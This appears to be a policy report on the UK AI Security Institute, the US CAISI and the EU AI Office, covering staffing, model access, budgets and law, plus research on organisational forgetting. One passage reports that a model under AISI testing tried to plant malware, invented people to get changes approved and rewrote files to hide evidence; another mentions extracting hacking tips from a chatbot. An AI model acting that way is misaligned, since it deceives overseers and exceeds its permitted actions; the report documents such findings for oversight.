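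Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said at the same time that the institute's work "won't change". This seems to conflict with dropping bias as a research topic, since it was in the 2023 remit, unless AISI had been doing little on it anyway. Most of the research did continue, and the new name described it poorly. AISI still studies how people might lose control of AI systems and whether chatbots can shift political opinions, neither of which is a conventional security topic.

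A bigger change came in July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and broke up DSIT. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and coordinates the rest of government. Dunlop argues in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination* that the break-up is a mistake. She writes that reorganisations like this can cost hundreds of millions of pounds in new computer systems, pay adjustments and lost work, and that DSIT had only just recovered from being set up in 2023. The minister for AI now has to work across two departments.

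Her criticism is mainly about the ministry. AISI moved as a whole, so its testers kept their colleagues and probably lost less than teams that the government split up. It is now closer to the prime minister, which helps while the prime minister is interested in AI, but a later one might not be.

### Who has led it

AISI has had three directors in three years. Oliver Ilott, the first, left in 2025 for a more senior job in the ministry. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reported that his replacement was Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer. Beaumont returned to GCHQ after about 11 months. Henry de Zoete took over in August 2026, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026).

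Several senior technical people have also left their posts, including Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist, and Yarin Gal, a research director. Leung gave up her full-time jobs at AISI and Downing Street at the end of September 2026 for personal reasons. She remains involved as AISI's vice-chair and as a security adviser to the government's new AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

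There is more continuity than this list suggests. De Zoete was Sunak's AI adviser and led the creation of the institute, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Henry de Zoete*. Hogarth was still chair in mid-2026. Nate Burnikell, the new chief strategy officer, had been there from the start. He was head of safety in the 2023 taskforce and later ran AISI's research and evaluation teams, according to the UK government's *Nate Burnikell*. UKTN presented him as an arrival from DSIT, but AISI was part of DSIT.

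AISI has lost some of its most experienced scientists, but it still has leaders who remember why it works the way it does. How much the departures affect testing depends on the hundred or so technical staff under those leaders. Their numbers have grown quickly, but the share of the 2024 testers who still work at AISI would be more useful to know.

### Do companies and ministers act on its findings?

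AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, who cite the ministry's annual report. Davies, whose team had recently needed about six hours to get hacking tips out of OpenAI's newest chatbot, told the New York Times that companies respond to such findings. Both claims are encouraging, but they come from the government's side. Confirmation from a company would be stronger evidence, because a company has less reason to exaggerate AISI's usefulness.

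In summer 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing Anthropic's Mythos model when the model tried to plant malicious software, invented people to get its changes approved, and then rewrote files to hide the evidence. Nobody had told it to do these things, according to Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours*, and the researchers stopped the test after about an hour. Anthropic accepted that the finding was serious, and its own assessment, published in October, called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". The episode reflects less well on AISI's precautions, because the model had internet access and its target was a real software project. AISI says no harm resulted.

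The best evidence of the institute's influence on ministers comes from late November 2026. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) briefed him on the growing risks. He read their conclusion to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, they believed AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but were "highly uncertain".

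Burnham also announced a cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair. AISI will publish proposed international standards before the next meeting of the G20 group of large economies, according to 10 Downing Street's *Prime Minister Andy Burnham*. It is hard to know how much AISI influenced these decisions, because a cyberattack had forced the work and pensions ministry's services offline the week before and Burnham had also been speaking to the heads of AI companies. But he quoted AISI's testers in public, which suggests he had read their work.

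### No law of its own

Parliament has never passed a law that establishes AISI or gives it powers. Burnham could move it between departments with an announcement, and a future prime minister could probably close it in the same way. AISI also cannot make a company hand over a model, report an incident or delay a release.

Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) complained that the government had introduced no such bill by December 2025. The government's legislative programme for 2026 didn't include one either, according to Jones's *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill* (2026). When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, a minister replied that existing regulators should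 oversee most AI at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025). That approach doesn't deal with models whose dangers need testing before anyone uses them, though it is reasonable for a hospital's scheduling software.

In October 2026 Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, said the government would "legislate wherever necessary". Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research body, pointed out in IT Pro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that his plans contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers.

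In November, Parliament's Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee said in *Guardrails for growth* (2026) that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to models before release, or any action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety. The committee wants an AI safety law and a new regulator, separate from AISI, that could pause risky training or block a release. AISI would supply technical evidence, ministers would decide which risks are acceptable, and the regulator would enforce the rules, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*.

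The campaign group ControlAI and the LabourList article instead propose making AISI itself the regulator. That would give the powers to the body that already has the expertise, and the government would not have two bodies competing for scarce testers. But the committee's proposal for a separate regulator seems safer for the testing. AISI relies on companies for things that would be difficult to specify in a law, such as frank conversations with the companies' own evaluators, and companies might be less frank with a body that could fine them. A separate regulator would, however, need enough expertise of its own to understand AISI's evidence.

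### The dispute over American models

The weakness of voluntary access became obvious in September 2026, when Anthropic gave its new model, Mythos 5.1, only to some American organisations. De Zoete acknowledged this in a letter to a parliamentary committee, but said that AISI still saw some of the most capable models before release and had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. He credited the "trusted relationships" AISI had built with developers.

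On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. An American official said the aim was to secure US systems first, and that this had been the policy for every new frontier model (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*). If so, the earlier reviews must have finished soon enough for AISI to do its own tests, since in April it published results on Mythos Preview within six days of the model's announcement.

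British ministers and officials lobbied the American government and the companies over the following weeks, including at the United Nations and at a gathering the King hosted in Scotland. Cavanaugh and Camilleri say access returned after 17 days, which matches the time between Politico's story and the first press report of a reversal. But Anthropic had withheld Mythos 5.1 since before the story, so AISI waited longer for Anthropic's newest model.

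On 12 October Narayan confirmed that AISI was testing the latest generation of models. The only one he named was Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The reported request had concerned OpenAI and Anthropic, so his statement was weaker evidence about those two companies than it sounded. He also cautioned that countries that rely on other people's technology have to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", The Indian Express reported.

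A short delay in getting access to a model can matter a lot. If AISI gets the model on the day of release, it can still warn the public, but the company can no longer fix a fault before customers start using the model. The testers also get less practice on the newest systems, where old methods are most likely to fail.

The law the committee wants probably would not have prevented the dispute. Britain could require companies to submit models for testing before selling them there, which might work on a reluctant company. It would be much less effective against an order from the company's own government, and the committee accepts that most leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction. Earlier in 2026 the United States had blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national, according to Business Standard. Under a similar ban, a company would have to keep the model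 out of Britain or break American law.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri instead want AISI to depend less on early access. They suggest that it do more research on how to verify developers' claims and trace what AI agents do, and that it help British testing firms become trusted suppliers. AISI could do much of this without any company's permission, but its testers would still need regular work on unreleased models to stay good at testing them.

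## What has happened to the American and European testing offices?

The United States and the European Union each have a government office that does similar work to Britain's AISI. The American office has had three names since 2023 and no permanent director since July 2026, but it still tests models before release. The European office has legal powers that AISI lacks, but its safety unit spent about eighteen months without a permanent head.

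### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Commerce Department created the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*). The institute was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement methods and technical standards. As in Britain, companies cooperated with it voluntarily.

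In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, complained at the time about "censorship and regulations" imposed in the name of national security. The office's work seems to have changed much less than his comments suggested. Slides from NIST (2025) show that CAISI stayed inside the agency and would be the companies' main government contact for testing.

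It is unclear how many people the office lost in 2025. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) mentions departures but gives no numbers or dates. NIST as a whole was certainly unsettled. Seven of the eight people named on the leadership changes page of its June 2025 slides were only acting in their posts, including the director, chief financial officer and chief counsel.

CAISI is small enough for a few departures to matter. AISI has more than three times as many staff, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. CAISI would then have fewer than about 80 people if the comparison uses AISI's total of around 250, or not much more than 30 if it counts only technical staff. But CAISI has kept some of its best-known experts. Paul Christiano, who used to lead model alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in July 2026, and Transformer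 describes its technical staff as among the strongest in Washington.

### Three directors in 2026

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, as CAISI's director. The White House removed him four days into the job. Anthropic was in a dispute with the government at the time because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked at Anthropic.

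The Commerce Department gave a blander account. An official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to go in a different direction. Mitchell's sources said Burns was still going through the paperwork for new staff. By either account, the government recruited a specialist and then turned him away, apparently for reasons unrelated to anything he did at CAISI.

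This could make later hiring harder. Much of the experience in testing the most capable models is at the companies that build them, so a rule against people from an out-of-favour company would exclude many good candidates. Eligible candidates may also hesitate to leave a well-paid job for one they could lose within a week. AISI has handled the same problem differently, by hiring from the companies and having its chair sell his stake in one of them.

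Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months. The Commerce Department gave no reason, according to Reuters' *Head of US AI safety agency resigns*, but an official told Axios' *Scoop* that the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, although the department's April statement called Fall "the next Director" and mentioned no time limit.

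Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting director of CAISI. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November. Raman is a former dean of engineering, so he should be able to follow the technical work. But he also runs NIST, and probably has little time to argue for CAISI in disputes with other parts of the government.

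Testing seems to have continued throughout. Two people familiar with the office told Transformer in July that it was still testing frontier models and doing research as it had under Biden. Reuters reported the same month that the office worked with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI.

The agreements with companies have survived too, though on changed terms. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover testing before and after release. They build on earlier agreements that the office renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions. In May the Commerce Department took down a section of its website about these agreements without explanation. The agreements probably remained in place, since Reuters still listed all three companies in July.

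### Has the office stopped publishing?

In June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, according to Transformer. That month Ted Budd, a Republican senator, asked two White House officials in a letter to let CAISI publish as much as possible. His letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026) also describes an executive order of 2 June, which told the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to develop classified tests of models' hacking abilities. The NSA's director would decide when to share the results with developers and researchers.

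The halt was not complete, as NIST released *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) on 17 July. It covers a Chinese model that anyone can download and run. CAISI found the model was probably the most capable of this kind when it came out, and about as good overall as an OpenAI model from six months earlier. Its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of American models.

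The simplest explanation is that the restriction never fully covered Chinese models. Budd's letter praises CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese models with American ones, and such reports are unlikely to embarrass an American company or the White House. The office may also have had special permission for this report. According to the Associated Press, Congress was asking in August why the reports had stopped.

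The office also still publishes advice on how to test. In December, NIST was inviting comments on draft guidance about measuring human uplift and had published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The Associated Press's statement that the office "has stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad. The office has mostly stopped publishing test results, and the GLM-5.2 report was still the newest assessment on its page in the autumn.

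This loss matters even if the testers are as skilled as before. Other experts can find mistakes in a published test, and Congress can see whether officials acted on it. Guidance documents preserve some of the office's methods, but they are weaker evidence than published tests that its staff can still apply those methods to a new model.

If the NSA builds a good team under the executive order to test AI models' hacking abilities, the American government could get better at this testing while CAISI becomes less important. Outsiders would find it very hard to tell whether this had happened, because the results would be classified.

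### A new name and a closer White House

Trump started calling AI "super intelligence" in September 2026, as Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* reported. By mid-October CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the office's job in almost the same words as the 2025 slides, with "SI" in place of "AI". The office still makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads unclassified tests for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

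A change in who manages the office could matter more. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, The Information reported on 12 October that the administration planned to move three of the office's senior officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology director, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, Lutnick had reportedly invited the two men to co-manage the office. In November, two former government officials told the Associated Press about a recent request for the office's staff to report informally to the White House. The two reports may describe stages of the same change.

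There is a good case that this will help. Earlier in the year the government imposed export controls on two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI seems to have tested the blocked model days before it went offline, and officials reportedly briefed Fall on its abilities. But Transformer reports that the decision came out of a struggle between people with access to the president, including his chief of staff and the treasury secretary, and that CAISI's tests had little influence. A White House official told The Information that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department showed why the office's leaders should be closer to the people making decisions. Supporters also hope the office will get more attention and money.

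AISI has close links to Downing Street, and its experience partly supports this argument. The documents that OpenAI and Anthropic published about GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that AISI found and none that CAISI found. These counts alone are a poor measure of influence, since CAISI may report its findings privately.

The critics mainly fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, adds that treating model safety as a national security matter encourages secrecy and draws attention away from consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. The office's influence would also depend on a few advisers, who may not stay. David Sacks and Sriram Krishnan, who led Trump's AI policy at the start of his second term, both stepped down in 2026. If three senior officials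 moved to the White House, they would also have less contact with their colleagues at NIST.

There is little sign of the benefits so far. Kratsios and Cairncross may have helped to run the office since April. In that time it has lost two directors and published few test results, and its annual budget was still $10 million in November. Their involvement may not have caused any of this, and six months is too short to judge. AISI's example suggests that closeness does less harm when testers can also publish, because a minister takes a bigger risk by misrepresenting a published result than a private briefing.

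### What would more money and a law change?

Congress gave CAISI $10 million in fiscal year 2026, the same as in each of the two years before, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. CAISI also has a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from the Technology Modernization Fund, which lends federal agencies money to improve their technology. This brings its total to about $15 million for the year. The Associated Press puts AISI's budget at about eight times CAISI's, while Transformer puts it at almost six times. These figures differ mostly because only Transformer counts the loan.

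Larger sums for NIST do not indicate the size of CAISI's budget. A presentation by NIST (2026) shows CAISI beside a separate AI programme in the agency's Information Technology Laboratory. NIST also pays the research organisation MITRE to run AI centres, one of them for NIST's work on manufacturing productivity. The $500 million award to the AI company SandboxAQ, listed on NIST's news page, comes from a semiconductor programme. None of this money funds CAISI's model testing.

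A bill in Congress, H.R. 9363, would double the office's regular budget and give it a basis in law. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and four colleagues introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) on 18 June. According to a summary by PRIA, a site that tracks legislation, the bill authorises $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032 for the office under a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation. Congress would still have to provide the money each year, and the section that authorises the centre would expire five years after the bill became law.

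The bill's biggest benefit would be stability. An administration could probably abolish the office now about as easily as it renamed it. Under the bill, it would have to get Congress to change the law or wait for the section to expire. That might help with recruitment, since applicants could be more confident that the job would still exist in a few years.

The bill would do less about the office's other problems. It wouldn't oblige anyone to act on a test result, and it might not protect a director. A wider draft AI bill would let the commerce secretary appoint the director, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026), and someone in Burns's position could still lose the job quickly. The bill does call for a study of whether the office should leave NIST and have more authority.

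The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 after adding some tasks, such as tracking how far AI systems can do AI research by themselves. Obernolte withdrew an amendment to raise the budget to $100 million, and another to let the office hire enough technical experts for its work. He told a hearing in July that the office would eventually need close to $100 million a year. According to Transformer, a House rule prevented the committee from going above $20 million. Members also withdrew an amendment about repaying loans, and the $10 million from the Technology Modernization Fund may have to be repaid.

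The tracker in the American Institute of Physics' *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) lists no action on the bill since the committee approved it on 25 June. If the bill does not become law before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

### Hiring at the EU AI Office

The EU AI Office, which opened in 2024, has almost the opposite problem. The EU's AI Act gives it a legal basis and a clear job, enforcing the rules for general-purpose models, but the office has struggled to find staff. It is part of the European Commission and has to follow its employment rules. These provide for permanent officials, whom the EU usually selects through large competitions, and for contract agents, whose contracts are time-limited. Contract agents can fill gaps quickly, but the office may have to replace them just as they become experienced.

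Pay follows fixed grades. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) puts base pay for senior technical jobs at $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office and $126,000 to $175,000 at AISI. METR, the nonprofit evaluator, offers $200,000 to $340,000. EU staff pay little tax, so the real gap is somewhat smaller. The fixed grades probably matter as much as average pay, because a manager cannot offer more to the one applicant who has done the work before.

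Nationality narrows the choice further. Commission staff normally have to be EU citizens, and there is pressure to balance the 27 nationalities, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. András Baneth, an expert on EU staffing, thinks this balance is a political wish, not a formal rule. The citizenship requirement has exceptions, but managers have reason to be cautious about using them. When the Commission chose an American as its chief competition economist in 2023, the backlash led her to withdraw.

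Hiring takes several months, and some candidates accept other jobs while they wait. The EU has since begun recruiting on a larger scale. insider.gr's *Κομισιόν* describes a competition for 240 AI specialists across EU bodies, with applications due by 13 October 2026. Salaries start at €8,911, presumably a month, or about €107,000 a year, which is much more competitive. Candidates take tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning, then a multiple-choice test on AI and a writing test. These could identify capable officials, but they will not show who is good at drawing out a model's capabilities.

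Despite all this, the office attracted some strong specialists early on, including Jan Brauner from Oxford, Simon Möller from Google and Friederike Grosse-Holz from AISI. At least two other people left for AISI in 2025.

Senior posts took longer to fill. The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until the end of 2025, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian article relaying Politico's reporting. Lucilla Sioli, who runs the AI Office, managed the unit in the meantime. In January 2026 the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving official who had worked on telecoms policy and research funding. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience in AI safety. That need not be a serious weakness if he can get things done in the Commission and listens to his specialists.

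The office also needed a lead scientific adviser, mainly to guide the testing of general-purpose models. It advertised the post in late 2024 and received dozens of applications, but had still not filled it by May 2025, according to Kroet's *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*. The post was still empty in September 2025, after the office had published its code of practice, which tells companies how to assess and reduce the risks from their models. Independent experts led the drafting, but the office had no lead scientific adviser of its own to take part in the discussions and remember the reasons for each choice.

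### How many people enforce the AI Act?

The European Commission's AI Office grew from 100 staff in May 2025 to more than 140 by June 2026. Pisonero Hernández reports in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office* that over 40 of them worked in the safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds. Counts of the unit from late July are slightly lower, at 36 in Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) and 37 in tportal. A few people may have left, or the counts may treat vacancies or support staff differently.

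The Associated Press's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reported on 31 July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. The article may have mistaken the existing safety unit, which is close to that size, for a large increase in staff. In September eight think tanks asked in an open letter for 160 enforcement staff by 2030, and AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026) still gave the current number as 36.

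The experts who led the drafting of the code wanted 100 people in the safety unit. The right number is hard to know, but METR employs about 30 people and mostly studies the risks from AI systems that act on their own. The AI Office has to cover those risks as well as hacking, biological and chemical weapons, and mass manipulation. By October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace of enforcement and the resources for it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

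Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to demand information and access to models, interview company staff during investigations, and order a company to reduce a risk or withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual revenue. For the biggest developers, 3% could be far more than €15 million.

Companies don't need the office's approval to release a model, but the developers of the most capable models must warn the office when a model in training is likely to cross the threshold for the strictest rules. Under the code of practice, they also send the office a safety framework and, by the time of release, a report on their tests and safeguards for that model.

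The office therefore depends heavily on people who can judge someone else's tests. The code lets companies choose methods they consider "appropriate" or "state of the art" as long as they justify the choice. If a company reports a low score for hacking ability, an official needs to be able to tell whether poor elicitation explains it. The official could demand access to the model and check, but would need somewhere secure to run it and a lot of computing power. Gardhouse and colleagues found no clear plan for how the office would get either.

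### Comparing the threats to continuity

Removing a leader is the fastest and most visible way to disrupt a testing office. The American case suggests that it may do little immediate damage to the office's technical skill, because the people who run the tests can carry on without a director for some months. It does more damage to the office's influence, because an acting director who also runs NIST is in a weak position to insist that the White House read an inconvenient report. Repeated removals could eventually affect the technical staff too, if they concluded that good work would not protect them.

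A short-term or small budget is easier to overlook. At $250,000 a year per employee, which is within METR's pay range, $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing power. An office that must ask for its budget every year also can't safely promise a researcher five years of work. The loan makes planning even harder, since it lasts only two years and may have to come out of later budgets. Yet CAISI has kept respected experts through three years of flat funding, so people evidently stay for reasons besides money.

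Slow hiring makes every other loss more damaging. In a hypothetical unit with 40 posts where people stay for three years on average, about one post will be empty at any time if it takes a month to replace somebody, and nearly six if it takes six months. An office can therefore be permanently short of staff without unusually high turnover. With such long gaps, the person leaving has usually gone before the new one arrives, so nobody can show the newcomer how the work is done.

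The remedies for slow hiring and political interference can conflict. Formal procedures are a large part of why the Commission hires slowly, but they probably also make it harder for a politician to appoint a director one week and remove them the next. AISI's arrangement, which lets it hire specialists quickly under rules set by an independent commission, is a reasonable compromise, and the EU could copy parts of it without changing the AI Act.

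Over the next year or two, I expect slow hiring to be the bigger danger in Brussels and political interference the bigger one in Washington. More money would help both offices, but in Brussels only if managers could spend it on higher pay and faster hiring. It would do little to increase the Washington office's influence while officials can ignore its results.

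## How fast do organisations forget what they have learned?

Organisational forgetting is the loss of an organisation's accumulated experience over time. *Organizational Forgetting* (Argote, 2013) lists some of the causes: people leave, records go missing, technologies become obsolete and social networks decay. The speed matters for offices like those in Washington and Brussels, because a unit that forgets quickly needs to replace departing specialists without a long gap.

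Estimates of how much of an organisation's experience loses its value within a year range from almost none to nearly all, depending on the trade. Nobody appears to have measured forgetting in an AI evaluation team, so the best evidence comes from studies of shipyards, aircraft factories, ambulance companies and engineers.

### How researchers measure it

Most studies start from the learning curve, the tendency for each new unit of a product to take less time or money as an organisation makes more of them. In the classic version, a ship that a yard built five years ago counts as much towards its experience as one it finished last week. Researchers who study forgetting let old experience fade:

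knowledge stock now = λ × last period's knowledge stock + new experience

The knowledge stock is the organisation's accumulated experience, weighted by how much it still helps with current work. New experience is the amount of work done in the latest period, such as the number of ships built or emergency calls answered. The retention rate, λ (lambda), is the share of the old stock that still counts after one period. An organisation with a λ of 1 loses nothing, and one with a λ of 0.9 loses a tenth of its old stock every period.

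The length of the period λ covers makes a big difference. A λ of 0.75 per month leaves 3% of the stock after a year without new work, while 0.75 per quarter leaves 32%.

Nobody can observe a knowledge stock directly, so researchers estimate λ by finding the value that best fits records of how much work an organisation did in each period and how well it performed. Anything else that hurts performance, such as a strike or a more difficult product, can look like forgetting unless they allow for it.

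The formula also implies that, at a steady rate of work, an organisation's stock of experience levels off at one period's experience divided by (1 − λ). At that point, new experience only replaces what the organisation is losing. With a λ of 0.75 per month, the ceiling is four months' worth of work.

### Did the Liberty shipyards forget?

The best-known estimates come from Liberty ships, the standard cargo ships that American yards built during the Second World War. They suit this research because many yards built much the same ship and became far better at it. The time to build one fell about eightfold, according to the blog post *The Organisational Forgetting Curve*.

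In *The Persistence and Transfer of Learning in Industrial Settings*, Argote, Beckman and Epple (1990) used monthly data from 13 of the yards to estimate a λ of about 0.75. At that rate, a yard that built nothing for a year would keep only about 3% of its stock of knowledge.

They also found that yards that started later were more productive from the beginning, so these yards had evidently gained something from the earlier ones. But once a yard had begun production, it gained nothing further from what the others were learning. A new AI testing institute can likewise begin with software and published methods that AISI did not have in 2023. If AI testing resembles shipbuilding, most of the institute's later improvement would have to come from its own work. This comparison may be too pessimistic, since testers can adopt another institute's software at any time, while a working shipyard can't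 easily copy another yard's layout.

Thompson (2007), in *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Forget?*, constructed new data from original records in the US National Archives. He found much less forgetting than earlier researchers had reported, and wrote that the true rate "may well be zero".

Thompson's result is hard to reduce to one number because other writers summarise it differently. *On the Determinants of Organizational Forgetting* (David and Brachet, 2011) cites him as finding that 35% of the yards' experience survived a year. *The Organisational Forgetting Curve* quotes a summary by Hidalgo that puts the loss at 3–6% a month, which would leave between 48% and 69% after a year. Thompson tried several versions of the learning curve, so the two summaries may rely on different ones. All of these one-year survival figures are far above 3%.

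The richer data let Thompson account for changes in what the yards were building. If a yard switched from standard ships to a more complicated version, each ship would take more hours. A researcher who had only the number of ships and the hours worked would see efficiency fall, and might conclude that the yard had forgotten how to build ships.

Estimates of forgetting also depend on the assumed shape of the learning curve. Productivity usually levels off, perhaps because workers have little left to learn, or because they are forgetting as fast as they learn and have reached the ceiling described above. Both explanations can fit the same data about equally well, so researchers who choose a learning curve that flattens too slowly will tend to mistake the levelling off for forgetting. A ceiling of four months' work seems very low for a shipyard, which is another reason to prefer Thompson's result.

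Researchers have had a similar dispute about aircraft manufacturing. According to David and Brachet, Benkard (2000) estimated that an aircraft manufacturer retained about 60% of its experience after a year. The economists Kleiner, Nickelsburg and Pilarski challenged this kind of finding, as Clement (2011) describes in *Is forgetting a problem?*. They studied two airliners, the MD-80 and Lockheed's L-1011. Two of the three economists had worked on the MD-80's costs at its manufacturer in the 1980s.

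Their model included strikes, parts shortages and the number of existing aircraft out of service for maintenance. Grounded aircraft matter because an airline may demand a spare part that workers then have to take from an unfinished plane. With these factors, the model closely matched the MD-80's actual costs, and they no longer needed forgetting to explain why costs rose when output rose. For the L-1011, they lacked data on parts shortages and used a substitute, but forgetting again seemed much less important.

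The study also examined costs around strikes, when supervisors replaced the usual workers on the production line. Costs rose slightly just before and after a strike and then quickly returned to normal. This is good evidence that a factory can survive a short absence of workers if its managers know how to do the work. It is weaker evidence about resignations, because strikers come back.

Thompson (2012) argues in *The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity* that there is not enough direct evidence for learning curves in organisations. Costs that fall as output grows may reflect learning, but they could also fall because a firm bought better machines over the same years. If part of the apparent learning has another cause, estimates of how fast organisations forget are also unreliable.

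### Paramedics who stay and paramedics who leave

David and Brachet studied ambulance calls to injured people in Mississippi. Unlike most earlier researchers, they had records of which employee did which job. They used about 613,000 calls from 1991 to 2005 to work out how much experience each paramedic and company had, and measured performance on the calls from 2001 onwards.

David and Brachet measured performance as the time between alerting the crew and delivering the patient to hospital, which averaged 36 minutes. Experienced paramedics can save time because they know faster routes, recognise injuries sooner and need less advice by radio. The comparison is reasonably fair, since dispatchers send whichever crew is close and available, so veterans don't get easier patients. David and Brachet also checked how long the emergency call was handled before the crew was alerted, which paramedics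 can't influence. This time was no shorter for experienced paramedics, so the link between experience and speed does not seem to be an artefact of the method.

When David and Brachet treated each company as a single unit, as the shipyard studies had done, they got a retention rate of about 0.70 per quarter. About a quarter of a company's experience would therefore survive a year. They then separated the experience of current staff from that of people who had left:

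- For paramedics who stayed, λ was 0.77 per quarter. Even people who remain in the job lose some of their skill, or find that it becomes less relevant.
- For the experience of paramedics who had left, the rate was 0.37. Some of what they knew continued to help the company for a while, perhaps because they had taught their colleagues or shaped how the company worked.

After a year, the company would still benefit from about 35% of a stayer's old experience but only 2% of a leaver's. The leavers' rate is less certain than the stayers', ranging from 0.36 to 0.50 depending on whether the researchers controlled for factors such as the type of injury.

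David and Brachet conclude that departures account for about 62% of organisational forgetting in these companies, and skill decay for the rest. They calculated this for the case where an average paramedic leaves and is replaced by someone with no experience. In a company where few people leave, most of the forgetting would come from skill decay among the people who stay.

The study also found that companies' hiring and departure rates were almost unrelated to performance when the researchers compared each area with itself over time. One explanation is that turnover rates don't distinguish between losing a veteran and losing a recent recruit. The counts of people who left OpenAI have the same weakness, because they count a researcher who had run tests for four years the same as one who had just arrived.

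Growth can have a similar effect. In *Turnover-induced Forgetting*, López and Suñé studied a firm whose productivity fell even as its cumulative output grew. They attribute the fall to new workers with less than average experience, who diluted the firm's knowledge. This is a case study of one firm, but it fits the worry about AI companies that double their staff in a year.

Lack of practice caused some of the paramedics' loss of skill. Each extra day since a paramedic's last injury call made the next one about a second longer. Experience with other medical emergencies, such as strokes, didn't measurably improve how they handled injuries. It may even have made them retain less of their skill with injuries, though these estimates were imprecise. An AI company that moves its testers to other technical work may therefore lose some of their testing skill even if they stay at the company.

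A paramedic and a driver do most of the work on an ambulance call, while AI evaluators depend on a larger group and on shared software. David and Brachet warn against applying their results to work that people produce jointly. Shared tools might make a team less dependent on any one person, but if only one person understood a tool, their departure might hold up everyone else.

### A team of ten evaluators

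There are no figures for AI work, so this example uses ambulance figures. A team of ten evaluators starts with 1,000 units of useful experience, 100 each. They gain no new experience for a quarter, perhaps because they have no new model to test.

| What happens | Calculation | Units left after the quarter |
|---|---|---|
| All ten stay | 1,000 × 0.771 | 771 |
| Four leave at the start | (600 × 0.771) + (400 × 0.369) | About 610 |
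| The four most experienced leave, with 175 units each | (300 × 0.771) + (700 × 0.369) | About 490 |

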